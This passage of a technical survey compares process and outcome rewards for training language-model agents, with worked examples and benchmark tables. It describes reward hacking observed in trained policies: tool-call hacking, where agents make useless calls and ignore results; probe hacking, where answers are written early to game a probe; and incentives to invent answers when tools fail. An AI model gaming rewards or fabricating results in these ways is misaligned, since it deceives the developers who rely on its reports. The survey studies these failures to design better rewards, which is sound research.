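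| Judge | Good rollouts accepted | Bad rollouts rejected | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 650 | 40 | 235 |
| Answer | 510 | 90 | 320 |

At least 650 of the 925 rollouts were therefore good, and a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with at least 70% of the labels. The completeness judge did better because it accepted more good rollouts, but it rejected fewer bad ones. It also had 235 billion parameters, while the judge used in training had 30 billion.

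The main results for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model are:

| Training | Completeness, normal tasks | Completeness, hard tasks | Right answers on ChineseSimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Supervised, planner only | 67.2% | 46.4% | 44.4% |
| Rewarded for the final answer | 69.6% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| RLTR | 82.7% | 54.5% | 51.6% |

The completeness columns measure the quantity that RLTR trained on, so they were expected to improve. ChineseSimpleQA, a set of factual questions with stored answers, provides more independent evidence. Li and colleagues kept 855 questions that two much larger models couldn't answer without tools. The score rose from 45.2% to 51.6%, or about 55 more right answers. A smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters improved similarly, from 40.0% to 45.6%.

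Part of this gain comes from training the planner separately, which already helped in the supervised stage. The separate planner scored 44.4% there, compared with 41.4% for a model trained to plan and answer together. The optimisation algorithm also matters. The table's two reinforcement learning results use Proximal Policy Optimization, and RLTR reached only 47.4% with GRPO.

### Finding more without using it better

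RLTR judges only the steps before the summariser writes its answer, so it can't detect a summariser that ignores or misreads the results. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* that rewarding the search for information mainly improves the search. They built 14,000 questions and recorded which passages answer each part. To answer one question, the agent has to find out who was king of Burma from 1171 to 1174, who his father was and which dynasty the father belonged to. If it finds passages for only the first and third facts, its coverage is 2/3.

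A four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO reached an average F1 of 51.25 on seven sets of questions when only the final answer was rewarded. F1 measures word overlap with the stored answer. Extra credit for searches that increased coverage raised the average to 54.34. The policy trained with this credit retrieved more of the recorded evidence, but when the two policies had found the same share of it, their answers were about equally good.

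Coverage relies on stored passages, so a search that finds the same fact on a different page may get no credit. RLTR's judge could accept that page. Huang and colleagues also tried checking whether the retrieved text contains the final answer. This check doesn't require stored passages, but an unrelated page can contain the same words.

### Tool-call hacking

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines tool-call hacking as earning high reward while the reasoning and actions don't depend on what the tools return. The paper studies research agents that search the web, read pages and query a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The usual rewards for these agents check the format and the final answer. A policy that knows or guesses the answer can pass both checks with calls that contribute nothing.

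The first of two symptoms they describe is that the policy settles on a narrow set of tools, much like the safe-tool shortcut in the previous section. When they retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools and the usual rewards, web searches made up 94.6% of its calls and page reads only 3.2%.

The other symptom is that changing the content of a result doesn't change what the policy does next. When Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a result with the single word "content", DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, then carried on. They report that this behaviour was consistent across questions, but don't give a rate. This symptom is more direct evidence than reliance on one search tool, because a policy that relies on one tool may still read what it returns.

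### Rewarding dependence on the results

Proof-of-Use gives every retrieved passage an identifier. After each tool result, the policy has to state whether the result was helpful, yes or no, and cite the passages it relies on. The reward is the average of three parts:

- **Citations:** a step earns +1 if its verdict and citations are well formed, agree with each other and refer to real passages, and −1 otherwise. The score is the average over the steps.
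- **Sensitivity:** a program changes the evidence and measures how the probability of a "yes" verdict responds.
- **Answer:** a judge scores how well the cited passages support the answer and whether the answer is correct. The weight shifts from support to correctness as the policy gets more answers right.

The sensitivity score compares q, the probability of "yes" with the real results, with q′, the probability after the program changes them. If the policy labeled the results helpful, the program replaces the cited passages with unrelated text, and the score is q − q′. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a score of 0.6, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.85 gives only 0.05 because the verdict hardly depended on the text. If the policy labeled the results unhelpful, the program inserts a passage written to look relevant, and the score is q′ − q.

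This test covers only one step per rollout in the main experiments, and it measures only the probability of a verdict. A policy could learn to give the right verdict on each passage and still take its answer from memory.

The reward can also be higher for a wrong answer with retrieval than for a correct answer without it. Suppose the answer part has come to depend entirely on correctness. A rollout with perfect citations, a sensitivity score of 0.6 and a wrong answer earns (1 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.53. A rollout that answers correctly without any tool calls earns (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.33, if its sensitivity score is zero.

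Dependence on a tool result also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The inserted passage may be false, so the test can reward a policy for trusting false text that looks relevant. Models already do this too readily. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave 14 models corrupted tool results, and for web search the models adopted them 68.0% of the time. Corrupted results often replaced correct answers that the models gave without tools.

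Ma and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared it with the retrained DeepResearcher, which had the same tools. The table shows averages over seven sets of questions:

| Measure | DeepResearcher, same tools | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scored by GPT-4o-mini | 60.2 | 67.4 |
| Overlap with the stored answer (F1) | 52.6 | 57.2 |

GPT-4o-mini also scored answers during training, so the smaller gain in F1 is the safer estimate. The Proof-of-Use model first learned to imitate GPT-5's rollouts. It scored 45.5 on HotpotQA, one of the sets, after that stage and 67.2 after reinforcement learning, so imitation alone doesn't explain the result.

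Adding an irrelevant tool also lowered the Proof-of-Use model's score less than the original DeepResearcher's. On a set of biomedical questions, the Proof-of-Use model fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher fell from 38.9 to 31.8. When a tool result contained only the word "content", the Proof-of-Use model marked it as unhelpful and tried another tool.

Ma and colleagues limit their method to tools that retrieve information. They argue that code and mathematics tools don't need it because their effect on the answer is easier to observe.

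### Comparing answers before and after a call

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, measure whether a call changed the answer for the better. Their models answer questions about images and can write code to crop, enlarge or rotate them. Just before the code runs, a program makes the policy give an immediate answer, which they call a probe. A second probe follows once the policy has seen the new image and reasoned about it. An answer checker gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The value of the call is

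Δ = score after the call − score before the call

Δ is +2 when a tool call turns a wrong answer into a right one, −2 when a misleading call turns a right answer into a wrong one, and 0 when the call doesn't change whether the answer is correct.

TACO uses Δ to decide which parts of a rollout should get credit or blame for the final answer. Suppose a group contains one rollout of each kind. Ignoring format, the final-answer advantages are +1 for the two right answers and −1 for the two wrong ones, and TACO applies them as follows:

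| Answer before → after | Δ | Advantage for reasoning before the call | Advantage for the call and later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Right → right | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A tool call gets no reward if the policy already had the right answer. A call that leaves a wrong answer wrong gets no penalty, so the policy can keep trying tools on hard questions. If a call turns a right answer into a wrong one, the penalty applies to the call and the reasoning after it, but not to the correct reasoning before it.

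TACO also uses the values of Δ to compute a second advantage for each whole rollout, with a weight of 0.15. In this group, the rollout with the useful call gains another 0.15 × 1.41 = 0.21. TACO switches this second advantage off for misleading calls, because it would also penalise the sound reasoning before the call.

As a result, a misleading call can go unpenalized. If every final answer in a group is wrong, the final-answer advantages are all zero, and the second advantage is not applied to the misleading call. Suppose that in a group of four rollouts, a call changes one rollout's right answer to a wrong one, while the other three are wrong throughout. The misleading call gets no penalty, and the other three rollouts each gain 0.15 × 0.58 = 0.09 because their Δ of zero is above the group's average.

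A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with TACO averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier tool-using model of similar size. On V*, which tests how well models find small details in large images, it scored 89.6% and took 2.3 seconds per question. The next best model in that group scored 88.7% and took 3.6 seconds. The models were trained on different data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward.

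### Probe hacking

Feng and colleagues also tested a reward that adds the two probe scores instead of subtracting one from the other. The policy learned to write its conclusion early in its reasoning, where the first probe could copy it, a behavior they call probe hacking. The scores add up to 0 when a rollout goes from a wrong answer to a right one, but to 2 when the policy writes the right answer before the call, even if the call is useless.

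The version that added the scores improved fastest at first but ended below ordinary GRPO on the training questions. It averaged 67.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 72.0% for the full method. A version that kept Δ but applied the final-answer advantage to every part of the rollout averaged 70.0%.

Subtracting the first probe's score from the second's removes the incentive to answer early, because an early answer raises both scores equally and leaves Δ at zero. But a policy that could solve the problem before the call can get a Δ of +2 by leaving the solution out of its early reasoning, so that it fails the first probe and passes the second. Feng and colleagues' proof that Δ resists probe hacking doesn't rule this out, because it covers only changes that shift both scores by the same amount. Their model's high accuracy and shorter rollouts suggest that the problem wasn't severe in their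 experiments.

### Separating the tool's effect from luck

Δ measures the combined effect of the call and all the reasoning that follows it. If the new image shows nothing useful but the policy detects an earlier mistake while reasoning about the image, the call still gets credit. When a rollout contains several calls, they all share one value of Δ.

Chance also affects Δ. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly half the time, with or without the tool, and its two answers are independent. A quarter of its calls will then appear useful and another quarter misleading.

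Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, reduce both problems by repeating the comparison. They sample four continuations with the tool's result and four without it, all from the same point in a rollout. They count the tool as helpful if the success rate is at least 0.5 higher with the result, for example if three of four continuations are right with it and only one of four without it. When they compared two sets of continuations that both lacked a tool result, chance produced an apparent benefit or harm in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 53% when one set had the real result.

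They use these differences to choose training questions, and they reward only the final answer. They argue that rewarding useful calls directly can make a policy call tools almost always or almost never, without making it any better at choosing its calls.

These comparisons all depend on a reliable answer checker, which is a problem for tasks with several acceptable results. In the earlier diagnosis example, where appendicitis and kidney stone are both acceptable, a checker might list only appendicitis as correct. A test result that moves the policy from appendicitis to kidney stone would then get a Δ of −2.

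Rewarding a search for making known answers more probable, instead of for leading to a right answer, can still undervalue useful searches when a task has several valid answers. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards a search if the retrieved documents make the stored answer more probable than random documents do. If there are several valid answers, it averages their log-probabilities. Suppose two valid diagnoses each have a probability of 0.2 with random documents, and the retrieved documents raise one to 0.8 and lower the other to 0.05. The changes in log-probability are +1.39 and −1.39, so the search gets no reward even though it made one right answer much more likely. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) also measures gain against a reference answer, and acknowledges that this limits its use on open-ended tasks with varied valid responses.

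### Separate verdicts on answer and evidence

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, train a four-billion-parameter model to find and use tools from a large collection. For tasks without a rule-based checker, a language model reads the task, the tool results and the final answer, and gives three verdicts:

- **Quality:** the answer completes everything the user asked for, with correct content.
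- **Faithfulness:** the tool results support the claims that the answer attributes to them.
- **Utility:** the tool results contain enough evidence for the task, whatever the answer says.

Each verdict is yes, partial or no, and only yes counts as a pass. The reward depends on the combination:

| Verdicts | Reward |
|---|---|
| All three pass | 1.5 |
| Faithfulness and one other pass | 0.5 |
| Utility passes but faithfulness fails | 0 |
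| Any other combination | −0.5 |

In the Beijing and Shanghai example, the rollout fails on utility because it has no evidence for Shanghai, and it also fails on faithfulness if the answer presents the invented temperatures as a search result. The reward is −0.5 even if the judge rates the answer plausible. RLTR would also reject this rollout. But if the agent looked up both cities and then misreported one, RLTR would accept the calls, while ParaAgent's judge should fail the answer on faithfulness.

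Yue and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 100 rollouts. It agreed on quality in 89% of cases, on faithfulness in 83% and on utility in 81%. If its errors were independent, all three verdicts would match the human labels only about 60% of the time. The experiments don't remove individual verdicts, so they don't show how much each one contributes.

The reward gives an agent little incentive to be honest when its tools fail. An agent that truthfully reports finding nothing passes only on faithfulness and receives −0.5. An agent that invents an answer also receives −0.5, unless the judge mistakes the answer for a faithful one of good quality, in which case the agent receives 0.5. A policy could therefore learn to invent answers.

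*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) similarly separates two judgments about each call: whether it was aimed at evidence the task needs, and whether the later reasoning used that evidence. This could locate a failure more precisely, but someone has to specify the necessary evidence in advance.

### Which errors each measure can see

The table compares four rewards on four kinds of error, assuming that their judges and checkers make no mistakes:

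| Error | RLTR | Proof-of-Use | TACO | ParaAgent's judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The calls miss a fact and the agent invents it | Yes | Yes, if the invention lacks support in the cited passages | Not if the invented answer is right | Yes |
| The results are sufficient but the answer contradicts them | No | Yes, if the agent cites them | Yes, if the policy had the right answer before the call | Yes |
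| The agent already knew the answer and the calls added nothing | No | Partly, through the sensitivity test | Yes | No |
| The tool returns false information and the agent believes it | No | Only if the answer is wrong | Yes, if the policy had the right answer before the call | Only through the quality verdict |

The last error is hard to detect without the right answer. *ToolGate* (2026) examined 309 calls in which a model had the right answer about an image and then received a wrong tool result. In 43 of them (13.9%), the model switched to a wrong answer. TACO would give those 43 calls a negative value because its checker has the correct answer. A judge that compares each reply only with the tool result would rate the replies as faithful.

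RLTR and ParaAgent's judge are easier to use when a task has many acceptable results, because neither needs a stored answer. But neither measures whether the agent used the tool results or merely wrote an answer that agrees with them. The sensitivity test in Proof-of-Use checks for this, also without a stored answer, so a developer could add it to either judge.

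## Combining process and outcome rewards

Outcome rewards often give every rollout in a group the same score, and policies can learn to raise a process reward without solving more tasks. Many developers therefore combine the two. It is hard to use the extra information in the process scores without letting them outweigh the outcome reward.

### How a weighted sum can favour the worse method

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

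R = w × P + (1 − w) × O

P is the process score, O is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and w is the weight of the process score.

Suppose a policy can attempt a task by a prescribed routine or by a freer method. The process reward measures how closely the steps follow the routine, so the freer method gets a lower process score even though it succeeds more often:

| Method | Process score | Success rate | Average reward, w = 0.2 | Average reward, w = 0.5 |
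|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed routine | 1 | 30% | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Freer method | 0.5 | 70% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The routine's average reward is 0.3 + 0.7w and the freer method's is 0.7 − 0.2w. The routine has the higher average once w exceeds 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44. In general, training favours the routine if

w > ΔO / (ΔO + ΔP)

where ΔP is the routine's lead in process score (0.5 here) and ΔO is the freer method's lead in success rate (0.4 here). If the freer method succeeded only 35% of the time, the threshold would be 0.05 / 0.55, or 0.09. Even a small process weight can therefore hide a modest improvement in success.

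The threshold also falls when the outcome check rejects valid solutions. If the check accepts only half of the freer method's valid solutions, the method's measured success rate is 35% and the threshold is again 0.09. If it accepts only a quarter, the measured rate is 17.5%, and training favours the routine at any weight.

A process reward that accepts every valid path avoids this conflict, because ΔP is then zero. TIER gives half of its points for the answer, and its other checks accept any well-formed calls that run, so a valid alternative doesn't have to score lower.

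The inequality compares average rewards, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each group, so training can favour the routine at weights well below the threshold. On a hard task, the routine might succeed 1% of the time and the freer method 3%, which puts the threshold at 0.02 / 0.52, or 0.038. With w at 0.01, the freer method has the higher average reward, 0.035 against 0.020. But in a group with two rollouts of each kind, all four fail 92% of the time. Their rewards are then 0.01, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training favours the routine in nearly every group. A version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean would keep the differences small, and on average it would favour the freer method.

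### Progress bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. The developer gives every situation s a progress score Φ(s), called a potential. A step from situation s to situation s′ earns the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the bonus is simply the change in the progress score. Over a whole rollout, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is the final score minus the starting score.

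In the flight and weather example, let the progress score be 0 at the start, 0.4 once the agent knows the flight, 0.8 once it knows the destination, and 0 again when the rollout ends. The table compares this bonus with a fixed bonus of 0.1 for every successful call:

| Rollout | Changes in progress | Total | Fixed bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right answer | +0.4, +0.4, −0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A, with the first call made ten times | +0.4, nine zeros, +0.4, −0.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
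| C: weather in the wrong city | +0.4, 0, −0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |

The fixed bonus rewards repetition. If a right answer earns 1, sequence A earns a total of 1.3, while a rollout that looks up the flight 14 times and never answers earns 1.4. A bonus based on the change in progress adds nothing for a repeated call. Ng and colleagues traced several known failures of reward bonuses to the lack of this cancelling form, and proved that no other form preserves the best policy in every environment.

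The final progress score has to be the same for every rollout. If each rollout kept its last score instead, A would gain 0.8 and C would gain 0.4, so the bonus would give partial credit for unfinished work.

Once the final score is fixed, the bonus has no effect on ordinary GRPO. All rollouts of a task start from the same situation, so each one's total reward is its outcome reward plus the same constant, Φ(end) − Φ(start). GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant, and then divides by the standard deviation, which the constant doesn't change.

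The bonus matters only if training assigns credit step by step. Suppose a group contains just A and C, and each call's score is the outcome reward plus all the bonuses from that call onwards:

| Call | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Third | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The average of the six scores is 0.17. Subtracting it gives C's correct first call an advantage of −0.17 and its mistaken call to `get_origin` an advantage of −0.57. Without the bonuses, both advantages would be −0.5. A and C begin with the same call, and that call's two advantages now add up to +0.67 instead of zero, so training reinforces it.

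Because the bonus doesn't change the best policy, it doesn't fix the faults of the outcome reward. A valid solution that the check rejects still gets a lower total reward than one it accepts. A rollout that reaches the right answer by unsound reasoning still gets the same total as one that reaches it by sound reasoning. A developer who wants to discourage unsound reasoning therefore needs a process reward that doesn't cancel out.

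### Making the sign depend on the answer

Several recent methods let process scores affect the total but use the outcome to limit them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, propose Principle Process Reward (PPR) for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. An eight-billion-parameter language model scores each search step on principles such as whether the query suits the question. A step that gets 4 points out of 6 has a process score p of 0.67. The reward for the step is

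r = p + o − 1

where o is 1 if the final answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. The answer itself also earns o.

The formula comes from subtracting an assumed average of one half from both p and o. If the answer is right, every step earns p, which is never negative. If the answer is wrong, every step earns p − 1, which is never positive. The step with 4 points out of 6 earns 0.67 if the answer is right and −0.33 if it is wrong, so a policy can't get a positive reward for searches that look good but lead to a wrong answer.

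The table shows the average share of exact matches on three sets of questions for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Reward | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Final answer only (Search-R1, an earlier method) | 42.9% |
| Process scores at each step, without adjustment | 38.4% |
| Process scores scaled to the size of the outcome reward | 43.6% |
| Sum of process scores added to the outcome | 44.6% |
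| PPR | 49.1% |

Adding unadjusted process scores gave worse results than using no process scores. Across all seven sets, PPR scored 37.5%, compared with 32.7% for the best outcome-only method. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the lead was smaller, at 40.0% to 38.1%.

PPR achieved this with a rather inaccurate scorer. The scorer was right on 61.3% of about 2,000 examples, which Xu and colleagues divided almost evenly between good and bad steps, so guessing would be right about half the time. The outcome term may have limited the harm from the scorer's mistakes.

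The formula also rewards some bad steps. In one of the paper's examples, the policy had to determine whether King Diamond or Bob Marley is from Europe. It searched for the word "query", got results about Quakers, and then answered correctly. The scorer gave the search 1 point out of 6, but the formula still gives the search a positive reward of 0.17.

The step rewards also accumulate with each search, unlike changes in a progress score. More searches therefore increase the reward for a rollout with a right answer and the penalty for one with a wrong answer. The policy settled on one search per question, but the experiments allowed only two or three turns, so it had little opportunity to add unnecessary searches.

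### Comparing wrong answers with one another

A process reward model can give a high score to a fluent solution with a wrong answer. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives the example of maximising (wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. A model assumed that all four numbers were equal and answered 0.75, but its orderly argument received a process score of 0.736.

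Their method, PROGRS, uses such scores only to rank wrong answers against each other. It computes the usual outcome advantage and adds a process term:

A = A_outcome + λ × (S − m)

S is the rollout's process score and λ is the weight of the process term. If the rollout's answer is wrong, m is the average process score of all the wrong answers in the group; otherwise it is zero. In the maximisation example, the wrong answers averaged 0.643, so the process term shrinks from 0.736 to 0.093 before weighting.

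Centring (subtracting m) matters most when every rollout fails. Suppose the process scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and λ is 0.5. Without centring, the advantages are +0.45, +0.30, +0.30 and +0.15, so training reinforces four wrong answers. With centring, they are +0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15, so training reinforces only the most promising attempt.

S also includes a penalty for uneven scores. PROGRS divides a solution into windows of three steps and lowers a window's score if the scores of its steps differ. Three steps that each score 0.7 give a window score of 0.70, but scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which have the same average, give about 0.47. The penalty can expose a sudden error, but it could also lower the score of a valid solution if the PRM wrongly gives one step a low score.

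Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with a frozen PRM:

| Training | Rollouts per problem | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 8 | 68.4% | 30.7% |
| Outcome only | 16 | 69.7% | 31.5% |
| PROGRS | 8 | 74.9% | 35.6% |
| PROGRS without centring | 8 | 67.8% | 32.2% |
| PROGRS without the penalty for uneven scores | 8 | 71.8% | 32.5% |

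Without centring, the policy scored slightly lower on MATH-500 than one trained on outcomes alone. Centring every rollout on the whole group's average didn't work well either, averaging 29.2% with four rollouts per problem, compared with 34.4% for PROGRS.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues centre rewards by subtracting a number only from wrong rollouts, which pushes the policy away from wrong answers as well as reducing random variation. This push may explain much of the benefit. They argue that centring only reduces random variation and leaves the average update unchanged, which would be true if they subtracted the same number from every rollout.

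The gains were less consistent with a seven-billion-parameter policy. PROGRS scored 81.5% on MATH-500, compared with 77.3% for one of the outcome-only baselines, but on AMC 2023, another competition set, it scored 57.0% and the baseline 66.0%. Across all six benchmarks, PROGRS averaged 42.1% and the baseline 42.6%. The comparisons use the same number of rollouts but not the same total compute, because PROGRS also runs the PRM.

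### Using a PRM only when every rollout fails

*VeriGate* uses process and outcome rewards in separate cases. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM. If every answer is right, there is no process reward. The PRM determines the update only when every rollout fails, which is common on hard problems. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had no successful rollout on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a competition dataset. After one pass through the data, the figure was still 39.9%.

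For these failed groups, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own PRM score and those of all later steps in the same rollout, so an early step can get credit for making good later steps possible. It then normalizes these sums by subtracting their mean over every step in the group and dividing by their standard deviation.

The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

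| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answers only, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation or by length | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores, on every problem | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, only when every rollout fails | 26.7% |
| PRM scores by step, on every problem | 21.7% |
| PRM scores by step, only when every rollout fails (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups made a large difference whichever way its scores were used. The paper's headline improvement of about 20% over rewarding answers alone is an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from one small benchmark, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. In percentage points, VeriGate's average lead is more modest, at 3.0 over GRPO and 1.2 over the improved version of GRPO. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the lead over GRPO is 1.6 points.

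VeriGate's advantages don't change if a policy finds a way to add the same amount to all the summed scores in a group, or to multiply them all by the same positive number. But this doesn't cover padding, because longer solutions have larger sums. Suppose one failed rollout has two steps with scores of 0.9 each, and another has four steps with scores of 0.5:

| Rollout | Sums from each step onwards | Advantages |
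|---|---|---|
| Two good steps | 1.8, 0.9 | +0.98, −0.73 |
| Four mediocre steps | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | +1.36, +0.41, −0.54, −1.49 |

The opening of the weaker solution gets the highest advantage, and the good last step of the shorter one gets a negative advantage. This can happen only in failed groups, so the policy has fewer chances to learn from it than if the PRM scored every rollout.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes PURE, an alternative that combines outcome rewards with the lowest process score instead of the sum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. The opening step would get 0.9 in the shorter solution and 0.5 in the longer one, and extra steps couldn't raise either score.

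### Learning process rewards from outcomes

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, needs no labels for individual steps. According to a blog post with the same title, developers train a reward model only to predict outcomes but can then use it as a process reward model (PRM).

This works because of how the model computes its prediction. It is a language model with parameters φ, and the reward for each token is

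r_t = β × log(π_φ(token) / π_ref(token))

where π_φ is the probability that the reward model gives the token after the text so far, π_ref is the probability from a fixed reference model, and β sets the scale. Training adjusts φ so that the sum of the token rewards is high for successful rollouts and low for failed ones. A token earns a positive reward if the reward model finds it more likely than the reference model does.

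For example, suppose β is 1 and a rollout has three parts, to which the reward model assigns 2, 1 and 0.25 times the probability that the reference model does. The rewards are +0.69, 0 and −1.39, which add up to −0.69. The predicted chance of success is therefore 1 / (1 + e^0.69), or about one third, and the negative reward for the last part suggests that the problem is there.

PRIME keeps updating the reward model with new rollouts so that the reward model can adapt as the policy changes. To compute advantages, it combines the process rewards with the outcome reward and compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation.

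Starting from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRIME improved the average score on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the model after supervised training. The final model beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned mathematics model on seven benchmarks with a tenth of its training data. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the process rewards, because reinforcement learning with outcome rewards alone would also have improved the model.

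*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out that PRIME works only with outcomes that are either right or wrong. The paper applies the same kind of reward to whole actions, and trains the reward model on pairs of rollouts for the same task so that the better rollout has the higher total reward. The method needs only a ranking of rollouts, which suits tasks where some acceptable results are better than others.

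### Scoring an early stage by its final success

Some systems divide a task between several models. *PARM* (Fan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies a pipeline for optimisation problems in which one model writes a mathematical formulation and another turns it into a program. A formulation can look good on its own and still be hard to turn into working code.

PARM, short for Pipeline-Adapted Reward Model, labels the output of each stage by whether it leads to final success. A program is good if it runs and returns the right optimal value, and a formulation is good if at least one of the programs written from it is good. Two reward models learn from these labels and choose the best of 32 formulations and then the best of 32 programs. The models that write the formulations and programs don't change, so the experiments test whether the scores help with selection but not whether they would be safe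 as a training reward.

The table combines results from four benchmarks with 284 problems in total. The counts are approximate because Fan and colleagues report rounded rates:

| Selection | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One formulation and one program, without selection | 56 |
| General-purpose reward models | 65 |
| PARM | 73 |

PARM therefore accounts for about half of the improvement, and the rest comes from selection with ordinary reward models. On school word problems, where the early stage writes a plan instead of a formulation, accuracy rose from 92.7% without selection to 96.3% with PARM.

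Requiring only one program to pass protects a sound formulation from coding mistakes, but it can reward a flawed one. If each program written from a flawed formulation has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of ten programs will pass in 40% of cases, and at least one of 32 in 81%. Using the share of programs that pass as the label would distinguish formulations that pass occasionally from those that pass reliably.

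Comparing optimal values lets PARM accept formulations that look very different, but PARM can also accept an incomplete one. Suppose the workshop from the earlier example can sell at most ten tables. The best plan makes only six, so a formulation that omits this limit returns the same profit of 540 and passes.

### When the outcome check rejects a valid solution

All of these methods rely on the outcome check, and they differ in what happens when it wrongly rejects a solution. As in the first section's patch example, suppose two of four programs work but the check accepts only one of them. A PRM gives the working programs 0.9 and the broken ones 0.4. The advantages are:

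| Method | Working, accepted | Working, rejected | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | +1.63 | 0 | −0.82 |
| PROGRS, λ = 0.5 | +2.18 | −0.41 | −0.66 |
| VeriGate | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The weighted sum penalizes the rejected program least because it relies least on the outcome check. PROGRS discourages that program less than the two broken ones, while VeriGate treats all three alike. PPR behaves more like PROGRS. Under PPR, a step scored 0.9 earns 0.9 in the accepted program but −0.1 in the rejected one, and even a perfect step in a rejected program can't earn more than zero.

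VeriGate is more helpful if the check rejects both working programs. Every rollout then appears to fail, so VeriGate uses the PRM and can reinforce the valid steps. PROGRS also ranks the working programs above the broken ones in that case, with advantages of +0.125 for the working programs and −0.125 for the broken ones.

PRIME trains its reward model only on the same outcome labels, so if the check always rejects a certain kind of solution, the process rewards will discourage the steps that lead to it. Random rejections do less harm because similar steps also appear in accepted rollouts.

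PARM's labels for formulations are also fairly robust to random rejections. If a formulation leads to five correct programs and the check rejects each with probability one half, it rejects all five only 3% of the time. But if the check rejects every program based on a formulation, it gets a bad label however many programs the pipeline writes.

A process reward can't help with valid solutions that the outcome check rejects if it makes the same mistakes as the check. This is likely if the process reward relies on labels from sampled continuations or on a stored solution.

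Training can also correct for errors in the outcome check. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of a checker's rejections to a small verifier model, estimates how often the checker rejects correct answers, and adjusts the training updates accordingly. When a checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, the adjustment raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2.

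## Process rewards as a form of oversight

People can correct an outcome check only if they can eventually tell whether the outcome was good. For some tasks, nobody can tell in time for training. The long-term effects of a vaccine policy, for example, take decades to appear. For other tasks, the outcome is easy to measure but also easy to fake. Some researchers therefore favour process rewards as a way for people to control which methods a model learns, rather than as a way to improve accuracy.

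### The case for supervising the process

Ought (2022), the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, made this case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. In an outcome-based system, developers adjust all the parts together to improve the final result. A process-based system divides the task into steps that people understand and supervise directly. Engineers took a process-based view of the James Webb Space Telescope, expecting it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

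Ought first argues that process supervision works when outcome data are missing. Suppose a model reviews the evidence on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. It clarifies the question, searches for studies, discards those with the wrong population or a high risk of bias, and summarises the rest. A supervisor can judge whether the model was right to discard a study without knowing whether the supplements work.

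The second argument concerns reward hacking. If a developer rewards a model that gives business advice according to reported profits, training reinforces whatever raises the reported figure, including misleading accounts. Under process supervision, an action earns reward only if the supervisor thinks it is a good idea before seeing the result, so corrupting the measurement of that result does not itself increase the reward.

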